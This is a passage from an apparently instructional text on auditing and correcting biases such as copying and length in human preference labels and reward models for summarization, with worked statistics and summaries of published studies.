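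The engineer can learn more from an output that is unlikely to deserve to win. Stiennon and colleagues tried *rand-3*, three random sentences from the post in their original order. Their larger reward model scored the reference summary above rand-3 only 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the smaller one. This suggests that the larger model gave too little weight to choosing the right content, although three sentences from a short post may cover much of it.

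Separate ratings for different qualities help explain why labellers accept or reject a trivial output. One labeller rated a Reddit post's title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", as a summary of the post. The labeller gave it 7 out of 7 for both accuracy and coherence, but 3 for coverage and 2 overall, so evidently didn't treat accuracy as enough. A labeller who used copying as a sign of quality would have rated the title higher overall.

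A trivial output usually has several cues at once. For example, rand-3 is copied, fluent and often long, so if it wins, we can't tell which of these the judge favoured.

### Measure how well single cues predict choices

To test a single cue, the engineer counts how often labellers chose the summary that had more of it. If labellers ignore the cue and it is unrelated to quality, they should choose that summary about half the time.

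Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's *bigrams*, or pairs of adjacent words, that also occur in the source in the same order, with gaps allowed between bigrams. Suppose the minutes read "the committee voted to raise the rent by four per cent from April" and the summary reads "the committee will raise the rent from April". Four of the summary's seven bigrams ("the committee", "raise the", "the rent" and "from April") occur in the minutes in the same order, so the copying score is 4/7, or 57 per cent.

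The table shows how often each cue matched people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, both written by the same imitation-trained model. If different models had written them, a better model that happened to write longer summaries would have made length look important. The "±" values are standard errors.

| Summary with... | One labeller | Majority of labellers | One researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
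| More copying | 58.0 ± 1.2% | 62.7 ± 3.8% | 62.3 ± 4.1% |
| Greater length | 54.4 ± 1.3% | 60.6 ± 4.0% | 55.5 ± 4.3% |
| Higher ROUGE score | 57.7 ± 1.3% | 59.0 ± 3.9% | 59.1 ± 4.2% |
| Higher score from the larger reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 72.5 ± 3.8% | 78.0 ± 3.9% |

The researchers favoured copied text about as much as the labellers did. The summary with more copying was the longer one 50.1 per cent of the time, so copying and length were nearly unrelated in this sample.

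The count alone can't show whether labellers checked only for copying in 16 per cent of judgments or slightly preferred copied text in all of them.

The results also depend on the type of text. On news articles, copying matched labellers' choices 49.6 per cent of the time, while length matched them 62.4 per cent of the time. An audit of the Reddit labels alone would have misled an auditor about which cue to worry about on news articles.

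The same count works for a reward model. On Reddit summaries from the larger imitation-trained model, labellers chose the longer summary 56.9 per cent of the time, and the two reward models chose it about 60 per cent of the time. The reward models may have exaggerated the labellers' preference for length, but the difference could also arise because a reward model makes fewer random slips than a person. Even a faithful copy of the labellers' average preference would therefore choose the longer summary more often than a single labeller does.

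### Control for a cue by regression

If a policy writes longer summaries than people do, the engineer will want to know how much of its win rate comes from length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a *logistic regression*, which predicts the probability of a choice from several factors at once. Theirs has the form

P(A beats B) = σ(a(A) − a(B) + b × log(length of A ÷ length of B))

where a(A) is a number for the general quality of the model that wrote summary A, and b measures the effect of length. The regression estimates all these numbers from the comparisons. For two summaries of equal length the logarithm is zero, so the engineer sets it to zero to estimate how often the policy would win at equal length.

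Suppose a policy beats the reference summaries 70 per cent of the time, which is log odds of 0.85, and its summaries are 20 per cent longer. If b is 1.25, length contributes 1.25 × log 1.2, or 0.23. The remaining 0.62 corresponds to a win rate of 65 per cent.

These inputs are invented, but the actual result was similar. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the 2020 policies over the references by about 5 points, but the larger policy was still preferred about 65 per cent of the time. Length also explained about a third of that policy's advantage over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

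Correcting for length with a regression can go too far, because it also removes credit for the extra information that longer summaries often contain. On news articles, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 1.28 points higher for the smaller policy's summaries, which averaged 166 characters, but only 0.14 points higher for the reference summaries, which averaged 314. The shorter summaries probably left out more that was worth adding, since we would expect a simple preference for length to affect both sets more equally.

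### Why a correlation does not prove a shortcut

A cue may predict choices because it is part of what the task measures. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this on a model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In each of two datasets, they found ten word patterns that strongly predicted the label. Five in one dataset and eight in the other occurred often enough to test. When they edited out the words but kept the review's meaning, the model's predictions changed by less than one percentage point on average. The words had predicted the label because positive reviews contain positive words, and the model didn't depend on the particular words.

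Models also don't always use the misleading cues in their training data. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a task where models decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither of the two models they trained relied on this pattern. Three other patterns affected one model but not the other, although both had learned from the same data.

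Two cues may also occur together. In the 2020 sample, an imitation-trained model assigned a higher probability to the summary with more copying about 62 per cent of the time. Labellers who liked natural-sounding text would therefore have seemed to like copying.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that a reward model can learn a feature that correlates with people's choices, whether or not it caused them. For example, if labellers choose copied summaries for their accuracy, the model can learn to favour copying.

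### Edit one thing at a time

An engineer can test whether a cue changes a judgment by changing only the cue. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other people choose between the two versions without knowing which one was edited. When an edit made the summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the improved version about 89 per cent of the time. The reward model undervalued improvements that made the summary shorter, preferring them only 66 per cent of the time (63 per cent in the paper's main text), compared with 76 per cent for people.

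This test uses people as the standard, so it may miss a shortcut that the reward model learned from them. For other pairs, the researchers knew in advance which version was better:

| Better version | Worse version | Smaller model prefers better | Larger model prefers better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | The same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
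| Title of the post | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The larger model almost always detected when a summary had the wrong person doing something, but barely lowered a title's score for repetition. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher when it ended with a pointless request for advice. Most posts in the dataset were about relationships, where people often ask for advice, so the model may have learned to associate ending with such a request with good summaries.

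Language models can now make the edits, which allows many more tests. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models add or remove one feature of an answer at a time, then compared the scores. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Formatting an answer as a list raised its score by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of requests, so an engineer who tested only the mixture would have missed the preference.

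A language model rewriting an answer may change more than the engineer asked for. Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies to make it less likely that one rewriter's habits explained a result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes having GPT-4o rewrite an answer and then rewrite the result. Comparing the two rewritten versions can cancel some of the style that the rewriter adds to both.

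He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, measured how often plausible explanations fail this kind of test. They gave GPT-4o two answers and asked which behaviours might have led a reward model to prefer one. They then added each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should have raised its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should have lowered its score. Across three reward models, only 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. A model they trained to explain scores did better, reaching 48 per cent at best. Some correct explanations may have failed because the edit was clumsy, but an engineer shouldn't accept an explanation just because it sounds right.

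### Search for cues nobody has suggested

The checks so far only work if someone already suspects a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this step. They show a language model batches of examples without their labels and ask it for surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any text. They run the code on half the data, keep the patterns that are significantly associated with a label, and test these again on the other half. They also use a statistical correction to limit false alarms from testing many patterns.

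They applied this search to the chosen and rejected answers in RewardBench 2, one group of tasks at a time:

- *Focus:* length and formatting were associated with rejected answers, and nine of the ten strongest patterns didn't depend on particular words.
- *Safety:* the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal. The odds that an answer was the chosen one were 161 times as high if it had this pattern.
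- *Factuality:* the main patterns were headings in Markdown, a simple formatting code.
- *Maths:* chosen answers tended to open like a lesson.
- *Ties:* length mattered, with odds twice as high, although the benchmark's designers had meant this group to be neutral.
- *Precise instruction-following:* none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on these patterns, so the results show which cues the benchmark would reward, but not whether any model uses them. Some of these cues may not be shortcuts. A refusal is often the right answer to a harmful request, so refusal language may be a legitimate cue, like positive words in film reviews. Correct maths answers may also open like lessons more often than wrong ones. The search can find only patterns that fit in a short piece of code, so the last group may contain cues it couldn't express.

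Movva and colleagues search for differences in meaning between answers. They turn each answer into a list of numbers, subtract one answer's list from the other's, and train a *sparse autoencoder* on the results. This network describes each difference using a few features from a larger set. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples, and a regression that controls for length estimates each feature's effect on people's choices.

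In votes from LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower, and using headings, lists and bold text with a win rate 19 points higher. When used to predict people's choices, the named features achieved, on average across datasets, 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. They also matched the reasons people had written for their choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

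This method can't detect a preference about something that never varies within a pair. If the association's labellers see only copied summaries, their choices can't show whether they like copying. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their lists of numbers are unlikely to capture correctness. On summaries, the method could easily find that labellers prefer copied text without showing whether they prefer it for its accuracy.

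Other methods produce similar descriptions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a list of written principles, which may reveal labellers' biases. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that being "longer and more detailed" was among the strongest predictors of preferred answers in a Reddit dataset. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead describes features inside the reward model and sorts them by whether they go with or against human preference. For projects that use AI labellers, *BiasScope* (2026) searches automatically for unknown biases in AI judges.

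Wang and colleagues search the reward model directly for shortcuts. One language model proposes features that might raise the score, another tests variations of the promising ones, and the search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but lower the rating from a separate AI judge. A final check by hand left 17 candidates, ten of which held up on new data. One was putting three spaces between words. The search reached it through a series of variations that began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward model's score. In a follow-up test, the reward model also gave higher scores for invented details about events that never happened.

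Labellers are unlikely to have chosen answers for their triple spaces, so this fault probably arose in the reward model's training. A preference for invented details could have come from labellers who didn't check facts. To find out whether a fault came from the labellers or the training, the engineer has to show labellers the same edited pairs.

Good results on standard tests don't rule out such faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in a particular position.

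### A worked audit

Suppose the housing association has 1,000 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same minutes by the same model. The engineer splits the comparisons randomly in half and tests 20 cues on the first half. Copying, length and naming the chair pass the usual 5 per cent test, but about one cue would pass by luck even if none mattered.

Naming the chair matches only 51 per cent of the labellers' choices on the second half, so the engineer drops it. Length matches 56 per cent, but this falls to 52 when a regression controls for copying. Copying matches 290 of the 500 choices, or 58 per cent. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 500), or 2.2 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 54 to 62 per cent.

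The copied summaries may simply be better. To check this, two committee members who wrote the instructions judge 200 comparisons from the second half, chosen at random. They pick the more copied summary 84 times (42 per cent), and the labellers had picked it 116 times (58 per cent). In 56 comparisons only the labellers picked it, and in 24 only the committee members did. The difference is (56 − 24) ÷ 200, or 16 points, with a standard error of

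√(56 + 24 − (56 − 24)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 4.3 points

The interval for the difference therefore runs from 7.5 to 24.5 points. Labellers favour copied summaries more than the committee does, but they may be responding to some other feature that copied summaries share.

The engineer tests this with 200 good summaries that each report the main decision of a meeting. In 100 of them, the engineer replaces the decision with a trivial sentence copied from the minutes. In the other 100, the engineer replaces it with a similar trivial sentence written in new words. Labellers then compare each edited summary with the original. They prefer the edited one 38 times when the new sentence is copied and 15 times when it isn't. All 53 choices are mistakes, because the instructions ask for the important points. Labellers make 15 of these mistakes without any copying, so they sometimes miss an omission whatever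 the wording. Copying raises the error rate by another 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 35.

The association had decided beforehand to hold back the labels if the interval for the difference between the labellers and the committee lay entirely above 5 points. It does, so the engineer doesn't train on the labels yet. In 350 of the 1,000 comparisons, one summary copies much more than the other. The committee members agree to judge all of these, which takes about 12 hours at two minutes each. If the committee, like the labellers, had picked the more copied summary 58 per cent of the time in the first sample, the engineer would have had no reason to hold back the labels, even though copying would have predicted the labellers' choices just as well.

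## Designing the labelling task so that shortcuts do not pay

An audit like the housing association's finds a shortcut only after the association has paid for the comparisons. The association can also design the task so that shortcuts save labellers little. Labellers are most tempted to pick the copied summary on sight when the form asks only for a pick, faster work earns more money, and nobody discusses their choices afterwards. OpenAI addressed all three conditions in its 2020 summarization project.

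### The 2020 procedure

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers to do the same and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors in all.

New labellers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, so labellers earned nothing extra by hurrying. Labellers still had some reason to hurry, because a careful but slow person could fail the speed requirement.

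Each comparison had three steps:

1. The labeller read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. The researchers called this a *naive interpretation*.
2. The labeller read the post.
3. The labeller marked a nine-point scale to show which summary was better and how confident they were.

The researchers found that the first step exposed ambiguities that a labeller who already knew the post might miss. It should also make labellers less likely to favour copied text, because a labeller who hasn't seen the post can't recognize its sentences. For example, in the first two sentences of the complaint about the boyfriend who plays video games, the writer greets the readers and says that the relationship has been great. A labeller who read a summary that copied those sentences would conclude that the writer was happy, and would discover the mistake on reading the post.

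Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement and to show labellers where they had disagreed with others. The researchers also did some comparisons themselves during the project and used them to work out how confident each labeller had to be to match the researchers' choices 80 per cent of the time. When deciding between reward models, they used only choices above that confidence level. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours or sometimes in individual video calls.

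The instructions changed too. In 2019, the only fault they listed for Reddit summaries was adding information, which a copied summary rarely does. The new instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. "Essence" meant representing the post well, so a copied summary that missed the point failed on the first quality.

### How much credit the procedure deserves

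On summaries from the smaller imitation-trained model, the part of the data that researchers had labelled most, labellers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4 per cent of the time. Across all the comparisons used to train the reward model, estimated agreement between labellers and researchers was 73 ± 3 per cent.

Labellers chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so we compare how far agreement exceeded chance in each year. In 2019, labellers agreed with researchers 13 percentage points more often than chance, and researchers agreed with each other 36 points more often. In 2020, the figures were 27 and 23 points. Agreement between labellers and researchers therefore improved greatly, although the researchers had selected and trained the labellers to agree with them.

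The results for copying are less clear. On Reddit posts, training on comparisons slightly lowered the larger policy's share of copied word pairs, to 46 per cent, but raised the smaller policy's share to 53. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the share fell from 56.9 to 51.2 per cent for the larger policy and rose from 59.5 to 64.8 for the smaller one. Both policies learned from the same labellers' choices, so the labels alone can't explain the difference.

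The project also differed from the 2019 work in several other ways:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Where the main policy started | Base model | Imitation-trained model |
| Summaries per comparison | Four | Two |
| Summary length | Usually 55 to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |
| Collection | Mostly online | In batches |

Starting from an imitation-trained model may have been the main reason copying was low in 2020. The 2019 combined policy started the same way and copied only 6 per cent of its sentences on Reddit, even though it learned from labellers hired under the old procedure. The new procedure is a better explanation for the improved agreement, but we can't tell whether the pay, the instructions, the feedback or the naive interpretations made the difference, because nobody ran an *ablation*, an experiment that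 removes one change at a time.

The labellers seem to have rewarded more than accuracy. The 2020 policies scored higher than the imitation-trained models on accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but most clearly on coverage, where copied summaries tend to do badly. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45 per cent of the larger policy's summaries and 23 per cent of the reference summaries.

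The procedure did not remove the preference for length. OpenAI reports that labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies wrote the longest ones allowed. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they put essence first and conciseness fifth, so a labeller who followed them carefully could have had good reasons to choose the longer summary.

### A reviewer's objection

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published the reviews of the 2020 paper, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. One reviewer called most of its claimed improvements on the 2019 work vague, and wrote that to "maintain high-touch relationship with labelers" could not be a good contribution.

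The researchers disagreed. In their reply, they accepted that methods of collecting human data are hard to test by ablation, but argued that the usual practice of hiring people through crowdsourcing websites and having little contact with them makes the data much less useful for training, citing the 2019 project as evidence. They believed that training and monitoring their labellers and giving them feedback had been important for the results.

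The reviewer raised the paper's score from 2 to 6, apologized for underestimating the work, and praised the results, data and models, but did not mention the labelling procedure again. Another reviewer had asked whether the researchers had tested their claim that offline collection was better than online. In their reply, the researchers listed the move to batches as one of the paper's contributions but gave no such test.

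The 2019 project shows that labelling can go wrong when researchers have little contact with labellers, but it doesn't show that more contact would have fixed the problem. Researchers could test this without training any policies. Two groups of new labellers would judge the same summaries under the same instructions, but only one group would get feedback and calls. The researchers could then compare how often each group agreed with the researchers' own judgements and how often it picked copied text.

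### Asking for a fault or a correction

The 2019 researchers had suggested a different remedy, in which labellers could describe or correct a problem instead of choosing between summaries. A labeller may be sure that one summary has a wrong name and that another leaves out a decision, but unsure which fault is worse. Two labellers might disagree about the worst fault and still agree that each had found a real one, which would make careless work easier to detect.

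Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models with small edits that were corrections of this kind. One summary described somebody who had smashed the writer's phone on seeing a picture of a tarantula, and a labeller changed its ending from losing "a good friend" to losing "a good phone". Across all the corrections, other people preferred the edited version about 86 per cent of the time. Labellers agreed with one another much less often about ordinary pairs, which were harder to judge because nobody had deliberately improved one of the summaries.

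Corrections could also make good training data, with the corrected summary as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one. If both consist mostly of the same copied sentences, the reward model can't reduce its loss much by scoring copied text higher, so it has to learn from what the labeller changed.

The new shortcut would probably be to lengthen the summary, since adding a missing fact is often easier than deciding what to cut. The published averages imply that about three quarters of the corrections made the summary longer. A reward model trained on these corrections could learn that longer summaries are better. The engineer could reduce this risk by asking labellers to make the corrected summary no longer than the original.

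Labellers may also report fewer faults if they have to describe each one, because writing a correction takes longer than clicking. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. The form could remove the incentive to overlook faults by requiring an entry whether or not the labeller finds one. For example, a labeller who finds no fault could paste in the words from the source that support the summary's main claim.

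### Rating accuracy and coverage separately

Labellers who look for copied text are using a sign of accuracy to judge the whole summary. If they rate accuracy and coverage separately, a summary can score well for accuracy without getting credit for coverage. In 2020, labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 using written standards. A summary that stated anything absent from the post, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy. One that left out important information needed to understand the situation got about 4 for coverage.

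The researchers used these ratings to evaluate finished models. To train on them, an engineer would have to decide how much each quality counts. Suppose a copied summary gets 7 for accuracy and 3 for coverage, and a paraphrase gets 5 and 6. If both qualities count equally, the paraphrase wins by 11 to 10. If accuracy counts double, the copy wins by 17 to 16. Labellers make the same trade-off when they choose the better summary overall, but they make it privately, and each may make it differently. With separate ratings, the engineer has to choose the weights openly and can change them later without buying new labels.

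Separate ratings add little work if the labeller has already read the source, but labellers can fill them in carelessly, for example by picking the summary they like and giving it high marks for everything. Longer summaries also tended to get higher coverage ratings, so length can still serve as a shortcut. Numerical ratings also bring back the problems that led OpenAI to drop scores from 1 to 10. The association could avoid numbers by asking separately which summary in each pair is more accurate and which covers more of the important points.

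### Splitting up a long source

When a source is too long for labellers to read, an engineer can divide it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) does this with whole books. A model summarizes short passages, then summarizes those summaries, and repeats this until it has one summary of the book. Training begins with the short passages, where a labeller can check a summary against the original text. At higher levels, labellers can use the summaries that the new one was made from instead of reading the book.

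This makes honest checking less work, so labellers have less need for a shortcut. But a labeller at a higher level may accept a mistake from a lower one, because the summary they are checking matches the text in front of them. A labeller who sees only one passage may also be unable to tell what matters. Suppose the association's minutes mention a roof survey early on, and the committee votes an hour later to raise the rent because of what the survey found. Someone who sees only the first passage has no reason to insist on keeping the survey, so a lower-level summary may have dropped it by the time the vote appears.

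An OpenAI summary of *Frankenstein* has both kinds of problem. It begins with Mary Shelley, the book's author, rescuing a stranger from a sledge. It then recounts the main events without explaining what the story is about. To catch these faults, labellers would need to check at least some final summaries against the full book, which brings back some of the reading work.

### Critiques and suggested answers

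A model can also generate critiques that list possible faults for the labeller to check. If a critique lists the vote on the rent as missing from a summary, the labeller can look for that vote instead of searching the minutes for everything the summary might have left out. But labellers could then take a new shortcut and accept the critique without checking it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe earlier results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also mention that a critic that reports more faults may invent more of them.

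Two recent studies tested giving labellers help with other kinds of labelling. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people mark which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but they didn't work faster. In the main experiment, people averaged 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with it, although an extra question on the assisted form may explain the difference.

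When labellers had seen the model's suggestions, the themes that most of them chose also matched the model's own choices more closely. The model scored better when the researchers graded it against those labels. Schroeder and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI suggestions increased agreement between labellers, but higher agreement doesn't by itself show that the labels improved, since it may only reflect people accepting the same suggestions. Simple checks of whether people understood the task didn't reveal the suggestions' influence either, because the failure rate was about the same with and without help.

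In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) could check answers against a key. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of questions about facts, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. In one arrangement, people saw up to three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. The table shows how often the most common answer among three people was right. Without help, it was right 62.5 per cent of the time.

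| | Three suggested answers | Question divided into parts |
|---|---|---|
| People right when the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| People right when the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Change over all questions | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help caught far fewer of the model's mistakes. Sonnet was wrong on about 35 per cent of the questions. People working alone corrected it on 12.7 per cent of all questions, and people with help on only about 7 per cent. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so something other than the help may have contributed to the difference.

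Offering alternative answers did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 16 per cent on another. Dividing the question into parts often left people with little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

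The association can't assume that labellers will learn to distrust bad suggestions. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the AI's first three suggestions made no difference to how people handled the next seven. It is safer to record the labeller's own choice before showing any critique, then let them change it. This takes more time, but the engineer can see how often the critique changed the choice and ask a second person to check those cases.

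### Quotations that a labeller can check

Another approach is to show the labeller evidence but leave the judgement to them. Suppose the form shows, next to each claim in a summary, a sentence from the minutes quoted in support of it, and a program confirms that the sentence appears there word for word. The labeller can then check a paraphrase almost as easily as a copy, so they have less reason to prefer copied summaries.

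Jain and colleagues tested this kind of help on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. People judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, either worked without help or saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and did worse than people working alone.

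Search results with word-for-word quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw the quotations were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt.

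In a later round, quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, lowered the odds of a correct judgment by about 27 per cent. The people came from the same pool but had more practice by then, and their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. A developer would therefore have to keep testing a form of help as its labellers improve.

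The results for explanations are less consistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people could easily open the evidence behind an answer. Explanations did not make them rely on the model too much, and they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. However, people who reported relying more on the model also used its explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more, so making evidence available may not help the people who most need to check it.

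Labellers can also take a shortcut with quotations, by noticing that one is there but not reading it. Jain and colleagues warned people on the form that a genuine quotation can be irrelevant or lack important context. The association could catch some careless labellers by including test questions in which the quotation is real but doesn't support the claim.

A more serious limit is that quotations attached to a summary can't show what the summary leaves out. They help labellers check paraphrases for accuracy, but the usual fault of a copied summary is omission. To help labellers notice omissions, the form would have to show important sentences from the minutes that neither summary covers. Someone would have to choose those sentences, and labellers might stop looking for others.

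### The 2019 instructions, rewritten

The version below rewrites the 2019 instructions for Reddit posts. It is for pairs of summaries and combines several of the designs above:

1. Before opening the post, read both summaries. For each one, write a sentence saying what you think happened.
2. Read the whole post. Write down its main point and up to two other facts that a reader would need.
3. For each summary, tick the points on your list that it gets across.
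4. For each summary, mark anything that the post doesn't support or that would mislead somebody who hasn't read it. If you find nothing, paste in the words from the post that support the summary's main claim.
5. Choose the summary that would be more useful to somebody who will never read the post. Missing the main point is as serious as inventing a fact.
6. Treat copied and reworded sentences alike. Give credit for extra length only if it adds something useful.
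7. If both summaries have a serious fault, choose the better one and tick "neither is good".

The 2019 summary of the post about the voting machine copied an imaginary vote count without the "E.g." that introduced it, and left out the main point, that nobody could draw conclusions until someone had investigated. A hurried labeller could have accepted the summary because all its words came from the post. Under the new instructions, the labeller would have to write down the main point in step 2 and notice in step 3 that the summary lacks it. Step 4 should reveal that the vote count was imaginary.

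If the extra writing takes a minute per comparison, 60,000 comparisons need another 1,000 hours, which costs $15,000 at $15 an hour. The developer could save money by requiring the full form for only a random sample of comparisons, as long as labellers can't tell in advance which ones. For example, the form could ask for the main point only some of the time, and only after the labeller has chosen.

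Labellers may find shortcuts in this version too. With Reddit posts, they could copy the title as the main point, which would often be good enough to pass. The developer could give some questions to several labellers, compare their answers, and look for people who always use the title or tick every box.

Nobody has tested these instructions. A developer could give one group of labellers the old version and another group the new one, then ask both to judge pairs of summaries, where one reports the post's main point and the other replaces it with a trivial sentence copied from the post. If the new group chose the summary with the copied sentence as often as the old group did, the extra writing would not be worth paying for.

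## Correcting a reward model after the labels are in

Relabelling may take too long, because the housing association would need another 2,000 hours to judge 60,000 comparisons again. If an audit has already shown which cue the labellers overvalued, the engineer can instead try to remove that cue from the reward.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest correction leaves the network alone and changes its score:

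corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × (amount of the cue)

Length is measured in characters or tokens, and copying could be measured as the share of the summary that also appears in the source. λ sets the size of the penalty.

The association's audit can be used to estimate λ. Labellers picked the more copied summary 58 per cent of the time and the committee picked it 42 per cent of the time, giving log odds of +0.32 and −0.32. If we treat one summary in each pair as fully copied and the other as not copied at all, a penalty of about 0.65 would move the average preference from the labellers' to the committee's.

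But the penalty treats all copied text alike, and some text is worth copying. Suppose the committee voted to raise rents by four per cent, except at Elm Court, where the lift is broken. The reward model scores three summaries:

| Summary | Share copied | Score | Score with λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the minutes, without the vote | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Own words, with the motion quoted in full | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
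| Own words throughout, without the exception | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The penalty moves the copied opening from first place to last, as the engineer wanted. But it also puts the rewording, which leaves out the exception, above the summary with the quotation, and the reward model had ranked those two correctly before. The rewording now scores highest, though it would mislead every tenant at Elm Court. No value of λ puts the quotation first, because λ would have to be above 0.6 for the quotation to beat the copied opening and below 0.4 for it to beat the rewording. The engineer could exempt text in quotation marks from the penalty, but the policy might then learn to put quotation marks around the copied opening.

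Length penalties involve the same trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested two corrections on FsfairX, an open reward model. One subtracted 0.001 from the score for each character, and the other fitted a curve of score against length and subtracted it. The table shows how often the reward model picked the better of two answers.

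| | Better answer is more stylish | Better answer is plainer | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The curve made a large difference to which answers the reward model got wrong, but none to how many.

Shinoda and colleagues also used corrected reward models to choose training pairs for language models. With a per-character penalty on a smaller reward model, Llama 3's answers became 28 per cent shorter. Their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers fell from 47 to 40 per cent, but their length-adjusted win rate rose from 38 to 44 per cent. Whether the penalty helped depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers was justified.

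### One output for length and one for quality

A fixed penalty can also go out of date, because the relation between length and reward changes as the policy's writing changes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, dealt with length while training the reward model instead. They gave the network two linear heads, one producing a quality score Q and the other a length score L. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices:

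loss = −log σ(Q(chosen) + L(chosen) − Q(rejected) − L(rejected))

They then added a second term to this loss:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

This term is smallest, at −1, when L follows length perfectly and Q is uncorrelated with it. Training therefore pushes the preference for length into L. The engineer then throws L away and trains the policy on Q alone. (The name refers to the Norse god Odin, who gave up an eye for wisdom.)

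The method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Judges may favour long answers, so Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length. Policies trained on Q did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, with either of two reinforcement-learning algorithms. A direct length penalty also helped, but less.

An engineer could replace length with the share of copied text, but requiring zero correlation would remove the part of the preference for copying that labellers had good reason for, along with the shortcut. In the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy that mostly copied was also far more accurate than the base model. A quality score uncorrelated with copying would have to leave out much of that difference.

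### Adding pairs that show the cue losing

The engineer can also add new comparisons and train the reward model further. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests this on five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

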